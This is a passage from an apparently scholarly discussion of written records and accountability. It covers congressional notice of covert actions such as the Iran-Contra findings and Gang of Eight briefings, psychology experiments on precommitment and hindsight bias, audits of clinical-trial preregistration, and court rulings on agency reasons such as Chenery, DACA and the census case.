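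Seven months later, NSDD 159 settled what Congress would receive on paper. Because the agreed procedures permitted oral notice, the White House concluded that officials had to hand over only the undated, unsigned "advisory". The advisory had to include the points that the agreement required, and officials prepared it alongside the proposed finding, before the president decided. But a member who kept one could not use it to prove when the CIA had informed the committee, or that the president had approved that description of the operation. A later rule fixed this by requiring that each chairman receive a copy of the signed finding.

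In June 1986 the committee and Casey added to their agreement so that advisories would also describe any substantial, nonroutine help an operation received from another US agency or a foreign government. The Iran operation was receiving both kinds of help, but the committee still knew nothing about it. The executive branch had insisted that the agreement and the addition both allow for "possible exceptional circumstances". The committee later wrote that the two documents had "neither the status of law nor the force of an unambiguous commitment".

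The mining also made Congress less willing to fund the contras, and in October 1984 it cut off their military aid. Over the next two years, both intelligence committees noticed that the contras were still getting weapons. They repeatedly asked whether the United States was responsible, and officials said it was not.

Snider reports that the CIA officers who briefed the committees on Central America tried to learn as little as possible about what the NSC staff was doing there. Some nevertheless gave answers that a court later found false or misleading. Deeks argues that Congress can keep questioning an official until it gets closer to the truth. That argument depends on the official knowing the truth and fearing the consequences of hiding it.

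### Telling only eight members

The Gang of Eight procedure grew out of two 1980 operations in Iran that the Carter administration disclosed to the congressional intelligence committees only afterwards. In January the CIA smuggled six American embassy employees out of Tehran, and in April a military mission to free the hostages at the embassy failed. Most committee members said they understood why they hadn't been told in advance, but Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, took it as a sign of distrust. He suggested that officials could tell a smaller group next time, "so at least somebody in the oversight mechanism" would know. Congress adopted the idea later that year.

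The sponsors did not intend the eight to keep the secret indefinitely. Senator Walter Huddleston, who managed the bill, said that the eight would decide when to inform the full committees and that the committees would write procedures for doing so. The Congressional Research Service found in 2013 that the committees' rules did not appear to contain any such procedures. It was still unclear whether the eight had ever used this power.

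Critics say that the eight are poorly placed to question anything. Representative Jane Harman complained to President George W. Bush in January 2006 that members in these briefings "cannot take notes, seek the advice of their counsel", or discuss what they hear with committee colleagues. Such a member must judge an operation's legality and risks alone, and months later can check a new explanation only against memory. Harman was writing about a National Security Agency surveillance program, not a covert action, but officials had briefed it in the same restricted way.

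Another complaint is that presidents use the procedure too often. Congress said in 1991 that it was for operations of "such extraordinary sensitivity or risk to life" that as few people as possible should know. Outsiders cannot test the complaint properly because they cannot count the restricted findings, but Reagan's findings on Angola lend it some support. In November 1985 the White House insisted on telling only the eight about a finding that allowed nonlethal aid. Four months later, officials briefed the full committees on the more serious decision to send weapons. It is hard to see why the full committees could safely hear about the weapons but not the earlier aid.

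For sensitive intelligence work other than covert action, officials often brief an even smaller group, the Gang of Four, made up of the senior member of each party on the two intelligence committees. No statute provides for these briefings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023), although the committees have reportedly accepted the practice.

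Something similar happened in March 1986, when Reagan agreed to give the Afghan fighters Stingers, advanced American antiaircraft missiles. Casey told only the leaders and staff directors of the two committees, two days after the decision. The committees had discussed the idea for a year, and CIA records show no follow-up hearings, so the leaders apparently had no objection. But Reagan relied on a finding Jimmy Carter had signed in January 1980, and the program's aim had since grown from equipping the resistance to driving the Soviet army out of Afghanistan.

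Defenders of restricted briefings reply that the eight are powerful and can go directly to the president. In May 2009, during a controversy over Pelosi's intelligence briefings, Representative Peter Hoekstra, the senior Republican on the House committee, told The Hill, "This is nuts, this saying, 'I couldn't do anything.'" He said he had once complained to Bush and got a policy changed. His example suggests that a private objection can work, but it came from a senior member of the president's own party.

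That year the House committee voted to let the two intelligence committees, instead of the president, decide how to limit briefings. In July the White House said that the president's senior advisers would recommend a veto. The Senate committee proposed keeping the Gang of Eight but tightening the rules. The House accepted this version, which became the amendments of 2010. The written reasons and the 180-day review give members more information. However, the law does not give the eight a right to take notes or consult a lawyer, and it requires a record of who received a finding and when, but not of what officials said at the briefing.

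### The case for limiting notice

The executive branch's main argument is that secrets leak, and some of its examples are real. In 1974 Representative Michael Harrington used House rules to read Colby's classified testimony about CIA activities in Chile, then told the press its contents. The following year, Colby's closed testimony on Angola reached the New York Times within a day. At the time, six committees were entitled to hear about each operation. A president has good reason to tell very few people about a hostage rescue, or to wait until it is over, because one careless remark could kill the hostages.

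Presidents have claimed that the Constitution allows them to withhold notice for as long as they think necessary. When Congress was writing the 1991 Act, its negotiators took "in a timely fashion" to mean within a few days. President George H. W. Bush wrote that he expected to give notice within that time, but that he would rely on his constitutional powers for any longer delay. According to the Congressional Research Service, neither side gave up its position. Robert Gates, Bush's nominee to run the CIA, said that he would contemplate resigning if a president withheld notice for more than a few days.

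People with experience of the system disagreed about the 1988 bill that would have set a 48-hour deadline. Goldwater, despite his anger over the mining, opposed it, as did former CIA directors Richard Helms and Stansfield Turner. John McMahon, who had pressed the White House for the first Iran finding when he was the agency's deputy director, supported the deadline.

The Senate Intelligence Committee offered a compromise in that bill. In the most extreme cases, the president could tell only the four party leaders in Congress, but would have to reconsider each week whether to keep the intelligence committees uninformed. This would have protected the secret while ensuring that someone outside the executive branch knew it.

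The risk of leaks is a better reason to limit how many members of Congress are told about an operation than to limit how much those members are told. Once a member knows the secret, keeping a note in a committee safe adds little risk, and the note could settle a later argument about what officials had said. In 1991 Congress also said it expected the executive branch to restrict knowledge of such operations just as tightly among its own staff. If dozens of officials know about an operation, telling eight members of Congress does not make it much less secure.

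### Military operations under other rules

Many secret military operations never produce a finding because they fall under a different body of law. Title 50 of the U.S. Code governs covert action and most intelligence work, while Title 10 governs the military. Congress exempted "traditional military activities" from the definition of covert action but did not define the phrase in the statute. Its negotiators explained in 1991 that they meant activities under a US military commander, connected with hostilities that are under way or that the government expects, in which the overall American role is apparent or will be acknowledged. Individual steps in such a campaign can still be secret.

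If special forces secretly scout a landing site before a bombing campaign that the president plans to announce, they will not normally need a finding. If the CIA secretly pays a local militia to attack the same site, and the government intends to deny any part in it, the president must sign a finding and report it to the intelligence committees. The same rules apply when the military conducts covert action.

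The difference affects who hears about an operation and when. The armed services and appropriations committees oversee sensitive military operations, but the Congressional Research Service notes that they usually get no advance notice. A Pentagon official briefs those committees every three months on some secret preparatory work, with a combined cost of up to $15 million. Such work is labeled "operational preparation of the environment", and members of Congress have complained that the Defense Department overuses the label and so avoids the intelligence committees. The military can fairly reply that commanders cannot seek a presidential signature for every reconnaissance patrol.

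In July 1985, the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee wrote to Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger that a hostage rescue or counterterrorist strike by special forces might fall under the intelligence notice law, the War Powers Resolution, both or neither. In the letter, now held by the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library, they asked to reach an understanding before such an operation took place. They also wanted to discuss covert programs in which the American role had become public, since these no longer met the definition that had placed them under the committee's oversight.

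## Experiments on people who commit to reasons or criteria first

Officials who draft a finding know that the intelligence committees may ask them to defend it. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how this kind of expectation affects reasoning, and whether people judge and remember more accurately after writing down a prediction or a standard. The experiments give fair evidence that committing first reduces honest mistakes. But people who must defend a choice they have already made tend to become more one-sided, and hardly any of the experiments involve deliberate lying.

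### Justifying a choice before and after making it

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people about four policies: affirmative action quotas, tuition at the University of California, a freeze on nuclear weapons and the death penalty. The researchers promised some participants complete confidentiality. Others expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a recorded conversation. The researchers told them either that this person was consistently liberal or conservative, or nothing about the person's views. In each group, some participants listed their thoughts before marking their position on a scale, and the rest marked their position first.

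Coders then scored the thoughts from 1 to 7 for complexity. A participant who saw only one side of an issue scored 1. One who weighed two considerations without connecting them, such as disgust at a crime and fear of executing an innocent person, scored 3.

| Expected listener | Average score, thoughts listed first | Average score, position marked first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 |
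| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Expecting a listener whose views they didn't know made people's thoughts more complex if they listed those thoughts before taking a position, and less complex if they took a position first. The reported test statistics imply sizable differences of roughly 0.9 and 0.75 standard deviations.

Tetlock and colleagues explain this by assuming that people avoid mental effort when they can. People who know what a listener thinks can simply agree, while those who do not know have to anticipate objections from several directions, and so look for weaknesses in their own view. People who have already committed to a position do not want to seem unwilling to stand by it, so they put their effort into finding arguments for it.

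All the participants who expected a conversation knew about it before they took a position, but this warning made them think harder only if they did their thinking before they committed themselves. Taking a position did not by itself make people one-sided, since those with no audience scored about the same whether they took a position before or after thinking.

If the same is true of officials, reviewing a draft finding helps most while the president is still undecided. The four working days that NSDD 159 allowed each review group could have made such early review possible. But the CIA's lawyers drafted the December 1985 finding after the missiles had reached Iran, when the agency already had its own actions to defend.

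The benefit was modest in absolute terms. Even the most thoughtful group averaged a complexity score of about 2, below the score for acknowledging two sides of a question. Complex reasoning is also not necessarily honest, because a person who anticipates objections may just prepare better excuses. But in Tetlock's earlier experiments, people who expected to justify themselves were less overconfident and less biased toward the evidence they saw first.

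Participants who knew their listener's views tended to shift their own positions towards those views. On a seven-point scale of liberalism, the average position was 4.80 with no audience, 5.48 with a liberal listener and 4.36 with a conservative one. This shift occurred only among people who had listed their thoughts first, which the researchers had not expected. Having time to reflect may also have allowed people to adapt their positions to the listener.

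In an interview with Beck (2017), Philip Tetlock said that some people shift towards their audience without noticing, while others make "elastic-band shifts", returning to their earlier position once the audience has gone. Officials who draft findings usually know what the senior members of the intelligence committees think. For example, after Congress barred spending "for the purpose of overthrowing" Nicaragua's government, the administration knew which purpose Congress would reject.

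Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed this research and concluded that accountability can reduce a bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse. Accountability is most likely to produce self-critical thought when people learn of it before forming an opinion and do not know the audience's views. It also helps if the audience is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares about both accuracy and how people reached their judgment.

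Those conditions do not guarantee a benefit. *The social context of accountability*, a thesis on performance appraisal, tested 191 people who expected a supervisor to review their ratings. The predicted gains in complexity and accuracy did not appear when participants did not know their audience's views.

Working professionals may also respond differently from students. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting about advertising copy with account managers, researchers and creative staff from several agencies. Accountability could encourage them to emphasize what was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. An official who answers to a president, an agency and two committees has several such groups to satisfy.

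### Answering for the process or for the outcome

An organization can judge people by how they made a decision (process accountability) or by how it turned out (outcome accountability). In the foreign broadcaster example, the first would mean asking whether the president's advisers had examined the evidence that broadcasts change votes, and the second would mean asking whether the favored party won.

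Early experiments mostly favored judging people on their process rather than the outcome. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, a chapter on how managers should evaluate employees, reviews this work and describes gaps in it. One difficulty is that people can follow a procedure without thinking, so a committee that checks only whether officials completed each step of a review may encourage them to treat it as a form to fill in.

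Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017), in *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, compared the mistakes that process accountability and outcome accountability encourage when conditions change. People held accountable for their process tended to follow the rules too closely, while those held accountable for outcomes tended to stray too far from them. Which mistake is worse depends on how good the rules are.

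Outcome accountability has a better record in forecasting. Researchers randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability and compared them over ten months. Those held accountable for their accuracy made better forecasts than those held accountable for their reasoning, and the gap grew with time. However, accountability for reasoning, or process accountability, led people to share more useful knowledge with others.

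Those forecasters answered many questions with clear outcomes, so they could learn from their errors. A president approves far fewer covert actions, and their results also depend on luck and other governments. A favored party can lose despite a sensible operation or win despite a foolish one. Judging a president only by the outcome would also make it more tempting to change the stated goal after a failure. But judging the process requires a record of what the president considered, which the law does not require a finding to include.

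### Choosing the standard before seeing the candidates

People can also reach the conclusion they prefer by changing the standard. Uhlmann and Cohen (2005), in *Constructed Criteria*, asked participants to evaluate a man and a woman for a job as police chief, one with street experience and the other with more formal education. Evaluators correctly recognized each candidate's strength but treated a strength as more important to the job when the man had it.

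In another of their experiments, discrimination disappeared among evaluators who committed to hiring criteria before learning the candidates' gender. A written finding might do something similar by defining success before anyone knows the result.

The evidence for the bias has since weakened. The original samples were small, and when researchers repeated the hiring study about fifteen years later with many more people, the result reversed. Male evaluators now favored female candidates, and those who thought themselves especially objective tended to choose criteria that helped women. Attitudes may have changed, or participants may have guessed the study's purpose and tried not to look sexist. The replication mainly tested for the bias, not whether committing to criteria first reduces it, so the better evidence for that remedy comes from other studies.

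*Pre-commitment and Updating Beliefs* (Ebersole, 2019), a dissertation, reports a series of experiments. In one, people judged research on whether home care or day care is better for children. Some first had to say whether they considered random assignment or statistical matching the more valid research method. People who had not committed to a method tended to reject whichever one produced results that challenged their beliefs. Among those who had, prior beliefs did not predict how they rated the evidence, and they changed their minds more.

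Some participants believed home care was better but used day care or planned to, so they had reason to hope the research would favor day care. This let researchers who reanalyzed the data separate the effects of beliefs from those of wishes. They found that participants' beliefs affected their judgments but their wishes did not, contrary to an earlier, smaller study. Because the experiment found no wishful thinking, it could not show whether committing to a standard first restrains it. An official who changes a story to avoid blame has a much stronger wish than these participants did, and committing first remains largely untested against wishes that strong.

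Ebersole also had people take a hard anagram test and report their expected score either before or after taking it. Those who reported beforehand were further from their actual scores, and then revised their opinion of their verbal ability more. Those who reported afterwards could give an expectation that fitted their result, so they had less to learn from it.

In each of these experiments, people used the standard soon after choosing it, with a researcher watching. Officials may not need to redefine a standard that nobody enforces, because they can ignore it. In the Iran arms sales, the administration ignored its own test for stopping the shipments.

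### Remembering an earlier judgment

A person can give a false account of a past decision without knowing it. In early 1972, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked Israeli university students to estimate the chances of possible outcomes of President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. After each trip, the researchers unexpectedly asked students to recall their estimates, or to reconstruct any they had forgotten. They then asked which events the students believed had happened.

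Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, report that about three-quarters of the students remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they thought had occurred. The share was 67 percent after two weeks and 84 percent after three to six months. Only 57 percent made the opposite error of remembering too low an estimate for events that had not happened, which is not reliably different from chance.

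Fischhoff and Beyth fitted equations to the typical answers. For an original estimate of *x* percent, the remembered estimate was about 54 + 0.37*x* if the student thought the event had happened and 7 + 0.63*x* if not. A student who had originally said 50 percent would typically remember about 73 percent in the first case and 39 percent in the second. The groups were small, with 23 to 41 students completing both rounds. Only 53 percent of the original participants were in class for the second round, and the researchers reached some of the others by mail.

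Later studies confirmed this tendency, known as hindsight bias, but suggested a smaller average effect than those figures might imply. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing the outcome and shifting one's judgment. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found an average difference of 0.39 standard deviations. This is close to the earlier result, since a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to a difference of about 0.35 standard deviations.

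People familiar with a task seem to show less hindsight bias, an earlier finding that Hertwig, Fanselow and Hoffrage (2003) used as one of their benchmarks in *Hindsight bias*. A veteran intelligence officer might therefore be less prone to it, although someone who knows how to assess a foreign election does not necessarily remember an old assessment well.

Christensen-Szalanski and Willham thought the main cause of hindsight bias was probably the way people process information, not a wish to look good. Learning may be part of it. *Hindsight bias through knowledge updating* (Kreis, Hermann and colleagues, 2025) set out to replicate experiments from 2023. In those earlier experiments, people's memories of their estimates shifted even when they had learned only about other items of the same kind, and their estimates for new items also improved. A president who has spent a year reading about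 a country may therefore misremember an old judgment partly because he or she now understands it better.

Davies (1987), in *Reduction of hindsight bias by restoration of foresight perspective*, had people write down their thoughts while making a judgment and later gave the notes back to some of them. Rereading the notes reduced hindsight bias. Asking people for a reason when they make a forecast can also help them remember the forecast. Warning people about hindsight bias seems to do little to reduce it.

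These results support recording the reasoning as well as the decision. President Clinton could not tell the 9/11 Commission why he had changed the February 1999 order on bin Laden. A few lines in his own words, written at the time, might have reminded him, or at least given the commission better evidence than guesses.

Notes help only if people consult them and are willing to believe them. Reagan told the Tower Board that he had no notes on his August 1985 decision, although his diary has an entry from that month. Even when reminded of the November shipment, he still believed that he had not traded arms for hostages. A note can correct a mistaken memory of an estimate more easily than it can change a settled belief about what a decision meant.

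### Clinging to a failing course

A commitment can also make people slow to admit failure. Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, asked 240 business students to play an executive dividing research money between two divisions of a company. Some students made the first investment themselves, and others learned that a predecessor had made it. They then heard whether it had gone well or badly and decided how to spend another $20 million. Students who had chosen the failing division themselves gave it about $13 million on average, while every other group gave the previously chosen division less than $10 million.

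Accountability can make people more committed to a failing decision. Tetlock and colleagues cite a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw in which decision makers were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a skeptical board. This complicates the idea that tougher readers make a written reason more effective. An official who fears a hostile committee has more reason to avoid lying about the original decision, but also more reason to insist it was right.

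Writing can strengthen a commitment even without a hostile audience. In 1955 Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard asked students to judge the length of lines while other people appeared to give wrong answers. Students who first wrote down their own judgments went along with the others much less often. Writing on a pad that they then wiped clean had a weaker effect than writing on paper. The commitment was useful here because the students' first judgments were usually right, but it would be harmful if the first judgment were wrong.

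This seems to conflict with Ebersole, who found that people changed their minds more after committing themselves, probably because the participants in the two studies committed to different things. Ebersole's participants recorded a prediction or a standard that new evidence could contradict. The students in Staw's experiment had chosen a policy, and abandoning it meant admitting a costly mistake. Someone who predicts that "the broadcasts will raise the party's vote by three points" can learn from being wrong. But the law requires a finding to contain a defense of the policy, such as "the broadcasts are necessary to national security," which no single result would force anyone to give up.

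Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, tested ways of making people less likely to persist with a losing investment. Two that helped were judging people on how they made the decision and setting a minimum target in advance, below which they would have to reconsider. The annual review under NSDD 286 was similar, but a review date only requires a president to decide again, while a target set in advance lets reviewers compare the result with what the president expected.

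### Applying the results to presidents and chief executives

Most participants in these experiments were students with little to lose. Higher stakes could make a president more careful or more defensive, and the research offers only hints about which. In the child care experiment, parents who had already chosen home care or day care were neither more nor less biased than people who only expected to make that choice. The choice has real consequences, but the stakes are lower than for a president who risks impeachment or a chief executive who risks losing the company.

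Findings also have many authors, whereas most of the experiments tested individuals who formed a view, wrote it down and later explained it themselves. Outside reviewers could help a group of drafters by raising objections its members had missed. But the group could also settle on whatever wording its most powerful member would accept, much as the advertising staff emphasized what their constituencies wanted to hear.

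Ghostwriting weakens the case for written reasons more directly. If an aide drafts the finding, the aide does the thinking that expecting questions is supposed to improve. Reagan signed the January 1986 finding after an oral briefing. Rereading it later would have done little to help him recover his own thoughts, because he had not written them down. A chief executive who signs a statement written by the legal department is in the same position. The record could still help the person who drafted it and contradict the signer's later story.

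The largest gap in these experiments concerns deliberate deception. Fischhoff and Beyth's students had no reason to lie about their estimates of Nixon's chances in China, and notes can help people like them because they want the right answer. Poindexter tore up a record that would have corrected his account of the Iran operation. For someone like him, the value of a record depends on whether another person holds a copy and can use it. The experiments did not test this.

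Lying and self-deception are not always easy to tell apart. Tetlock's participants shifted their views towards their audience's, sometimes on purpose and sometimes without realizing it, and an official may choose a reason because it is convenient and later come to believe it. A record made before the official chooses that reason may be most useful to someone like this, who still cares about being right and has not yet decided what to hide.

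## Audits that compare what was written first with what came later

Most volunteers in the experiments had little reason to hide anything, but medical researchers, government lawyers and FBI agents often have a result, a policy or a case to protect. Outsiders have compared what such people wrote first with what they claimed later, or with the evidence in their files. The best statistics come from science. Court cases show what happens when a reader can overturn the decision. Secret surveillance applications most resemble covert action findings because the people they affect rarely see them.

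### Heart trials before and after registration

A trial of a heart drug may record deaths, strokes, blood pressure and many other measures. Suppose the drug does nothing, and researchers test 20 unrelated measures at the usual 5 percent threshold. Each has a 2.5 percent chance of falsely showing a benefit, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40 percent. Researchers who can choose their main measure after seeing the results will therefore often be able to report a benefit that isn't real.

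Preregistration, which means filing a study's hypotheses and analysis plan before seeing the data, removes some of that freedom. In medicine, researchers enter the trial in a public registry and name its primary outcome, the main measure they will use to judge the treatment.

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 on, only 2 (8 percent) did. All of the later trials but none of the earlier ones had been registered before publication.

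Of the 25 later trials, 12 found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If the researchers had been free to make those measures their primary outcomes, the success rate might have looked similar to the rate before 2000.

But the comparison cannot prove that registration caused the drop. Every registered trial was also a later trial, so anything else that changed around 2000 could explain the difference. Kaplan and Irvin could make some rival explanations less likely. For example, 60 percent of the earlier trials and 64 percent of the later ones used a placebo for comparison, so tougher comparisons probably weren't the reason. However, ordinary heart care had improved, which made it harder for a new treatment to add anything, and the institute had become directly involved in running most of the trials. To separate these causes, researchers would need registered and unregistered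 trials from the same years, ideally with registration assigned at random.

"Preregistration" also did not always mean registration before a trial began. Kaplan and Irvin list start dates before 1997, the year Congress created the registry, for 12 of the 25 later trials. Researchers must have registered those 12 after starting them, though they may have done so before they knew the results.

### Registration with and without a detailed plan

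Economists can register a study without saying much about how they will analyze it. In *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) could therefore separate the act of registering from what researchers filed. They collected 15,992 test results from 314 articles on randomized trials in 15 leading economics journals. Researchers had preregistered 83 of the studies, and 44 of those registrations included a detailed analysis plan.

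Brodeur and colleagues looked for signs of p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until a result becomes statistically significant. A result is significant at the 5 percent level when its test statistic, *z*, exceeds 1.96. If researchers didn't p-hack and journals didn't favor significant results, about as many results should fall just above 1.96 as just below it. The team therefore compared the number of results between 1.96 − *h* and 1.96 with the number between 1.96 and 1.96 + *h*, using 0.5 and smaller values for *h*. A surplus just above 1.96 suggests that researchers or journals have been selecting results.

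Registration alone made almost no difference. Results from preregistered studies were about 2 percentage points less likely to fall just above the threshold for statistical significance, a difference well within the range of chance. Among preregistered studies, however, results were about 10 points less likely to fall just above the threshold if the study had a detailed plan. Significant results were an estimated 1.38 times as likely to be published as nonsignificant ones for studies with a plan, and 2.09 times as likely for registered studies without one.

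This supports the idea that a record has to be specific, but less firmly than it first appears. The difference between studies with and without a plan disappeared at the looser 10 percent threshold. Studies with a plan also did not differ reliably from unregistered studies. Perhaps researchers who wanted to keep their options open registered without a plan, in which case having a plan was more a sign of a careful researcher than a cause of careful work. Brodeur and colleagues did not include this part of the analysis in their own preregistered plan, and they call it exploratory. They also warn that the benefit might not last if journals made plans compulsory, since researchers who now write them by choice may take them more seriously.

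Many registrations were too vague to rule out much. Researchers who register "health outcomes" have far more freedom to choose which results to report than those who register the incidence of cardiac arrest. About a third of the main estimates in the preregistered articles were for outcomes that were not in the registration.

In psychology, where preregistration normally includes a plan, the results are less encouraging. In *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar non-preregistered ones. Matching avoids much of the before-and-after problem, although researchers still chose whether to preregister. The two groups reported significant results about equally often and had similar effect sizes, but the preregistered studies had larger samples, averaging 960 participants against 537.

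One possible reason is that researchers don't follow their plans. The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* describes work by Peter Clayson's team, which found 92 published brain-wave studies with a preregistration and judged that only 15 had fully kept to it. Clayson did not think this implied fraud. Busy researchers may not bother to report small changes that they expect to make no difference.

### Switched outcomes and absent readers

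In late 2015 a team at Oxford checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) compared each article with the trial's protocol or registry entry from before the trial began. The team did not count changes that the researchers had disclosed, but 58 of the 67 trials (87 percent) still had discrepancies.

That figure includes minor lapses, such as leaving out one of a dozen secondary outcomes. But researchers correctly reported only 76 percent of the primary outcomes they had named in advance, and in 13 of the trials they left at least one primary outcome unreported. They also added 365 new outcomes without saying that they were new.

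Goldacre's team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter. *The Lancet* printed most of the letters it received, after an average delay of 150 days. Editors at the *New England Journal* said "any interested reader" could compare the documents. The team had found comparing them took one to seven hours per trial.

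The team criticized only undisclosed changes to planned outcomes. Editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine* objected that specifying outcomes in advance "is not an altar at which to worship", because the original plan may turn out to be flawed. Researchers do sometimes need to change a plan, but they can disclose the change, much as a president can openly revise an operation's purpose in a new Memorandum of Notification.

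Later audits suggest the problem has persisted. In *Prevalence of Prospective Registration and Primary Outcome Discrepancies*, Cristea, Naudet and colleagues examined a random sample of 130 trials published in 2024. Researchers had registered 69 of them on time, and 24 of those had substantive changes to their primary outcomes. Only 37 of the 130 trials, or 28 percent, were both registered on time and reported without a substantive change to their primary outcomes.

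Forbes, Lackey and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing selective outcome reporting in sleep disorder trials*, found that researchers had changed the registered outcomes in 51 of 54 trials. The most common change made an outcome clearer or more specific, but 26 of the trials had a change likely to affect how readers interpreted the primary outcome. Researchers usually entered the changes after they had finished collecting the data for that outcome, and in about nine in ten of the trials with changes, the researchers disclosed none of them. The registry keeps every version, but a reader would have had to look for the original.

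Few readers seem to compare a preregistration with the finished article. *Some Data Indicating that Editors and Reviewers Do Not Check Preregistrations* examines the published reviews of 201 articles in the PLOS family of journals. An editor or reviewer mentioned the preregistration in 43 percent of cases, reported opening it in 14 percent, and clearly compared it with the article in 10 percent. Some may have checked without saying so. In the earlier model of deterrence, the expected loss from a specific record was 3.6 when a reader had a 0.5 chance of seeing it. If that chance falls to 0.1, the expected loss falls to 0.72, well below the gain of 2 from a false account.

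An obvious remedy is to show reviewers the record. *Peer Reviewed Evaluation of Registered End Points of Randomized Trials*, by Jones, Adams and colleagues, tested this at 13 medical journals. Each journal began with its usual process and then, at a randomly chosen time, started giving reviewers a sheet that listed the trial's registered primary outcomes. Published outcomes matched clearly registered ones in 38 percent of articles reviewed the usual way and 40 percent of those reviewed with the sheet. Reviewers, who had not been asked to enforce the registered outcomes, apparently made little use of the sheet, though the sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

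Software could make checking much faster. *RegCheck* (Cummins, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that finds the relevant passages in a registration and an article, then uses a language model to judge whether they agree. The tool shows the exact passages so that a person can check the judgment. It could remove the excuse that comparison takes hours, but an editor would still have to act on what it found.

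### Courts and the reasons an agency gave at the time

Federal judges have the power that those reviewers lacked. In *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), the Supreme Court held that courts may uphold an agency's decision only on the grounds the agency gave at the time. If the agency's lawyers think of a better reason during the lawsuit, the judges must ignore it.

The agency can, however, decide again, as the Securities and Exchange Commission did in *Chenery*. The commission had stopped a company's managers from profiting on shares they bought during a reorganization, relying on court precedents that the justices thought did not support its decision. It then reached the same result for policy reasons of its own, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision in 1947. The rule therefore lets an agency change its reasons only by making a new, separately dated decision and taking responsibility for it.

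The Supreme Court's *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of University of California* (2020) shows how much this can matter. Since 2012, the Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals program (DACA) had let some immigrants who came to the United States as children work and had protected them from deportation. About 700,000 people had used it. In September 2017 Elaine Duke, the acting secretary of homeland security, ended the program on the ground that it was unlawful.

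A district court found Duke's explanation inadequate and gave the department time to improve it. Nine months after Duke's decision, her successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, wrote a second memorandum. Nielsen could have made a new decision, but she stood by Duke's and added policy reasons for ending the program even if it was lawful.

The justices refused, by five votes to four, to consider the new reasons. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that because Nielsen had left Duke's decision in place, she could only elaborate on Duke's reasons. He found that her own reasons had little to do with Duke's and were mostly "post hoc rationalization". Duke's reasons alone could not support the decision, partly because Duke had not considered keeping the protection from deportation while ending the benefits that came with it. Notice & Comment's *What the DACA Rescission Case Means for Administrative Law* points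 out that everyone agreed the department could still end the program if it did so properly.

The government had a fair argument for counting the second memorandum. According to another post on Notice & Comment, the government said that the district court had invited the memorandum and that Nielsen was the official responsible for immigration policy. Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed in dissent that the memorandum should count. According to LexisNexis (2020), he thought Nielsen had expanded on the original explanation rather than replaced it. The nine justices had both documents and still disagreed about whether the second contained a new reason. The comparison would have been even harder if Duke had given a vaguer reason than illegality.

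Walters (2020), in *Why Proceduralism Won't Save Us from Trump*, doubted that the rule would restrain the department for long, since the department could try again with better paperwork. But the delay mattered, because the administration restricted the program that summer and still had not ended it when it left office in January 2021.

### The census case and the test for pretext

Under the *Chenery* rule, courts compare an agency's original explanation with the one it gives in court, so an agency that gives a false reason at the start and repeats it in court will pass. To catch that, judges have to compare the stated reason with the real one, which they are usually reluctant to do.

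They did so in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). In March 2018 Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross announced that the 2020 census would ask whether people were citizens. He said the Justice Department had requested the question because it needed better data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. The request was dated before his decision, so anyone who looked only at those two documents would have found them consistent.

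Other papers, however, showed that Ross had begun exploring a citizenship question soon after taking office, more than a year before his announcement. His staff then looked for another agency to ask for it, first trying the Department of Homeland Security and the Justice Department's immigration review office, neither of which enforces the Voting Rights Act. After those attempts failed, they turned to the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, which does. Nothing from those early months suggested that he was thinking about the Voting Rights Act.

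The Supreme Court's test for pretext, a stated reason that hides the actual one, is deliberately hard to meet. Judges normally accept an agency's stated reason if the evidence supports it, even if officials had other, unstated reasons. Politicians nearly always have mixed motives, and a cabinet secretary may come into office already wanting a policy. A challenger must present strong evidence of bad faith or improper behavior before questioning officials about their thinking. Judges can then consider whether the whole record fits the stated reason.

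In Department of Commerce v. New York (2019), five justices concluded that the evidence did not match the Commerce Department's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census, which was to help enforce the Voting Rights Act. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that this explanation seemed "contrived", although he also found that the evidence could have supported a decision to ask the question. The Court sent the matter back to the department, and the administration soon dropped the question because it had to print the census forms.

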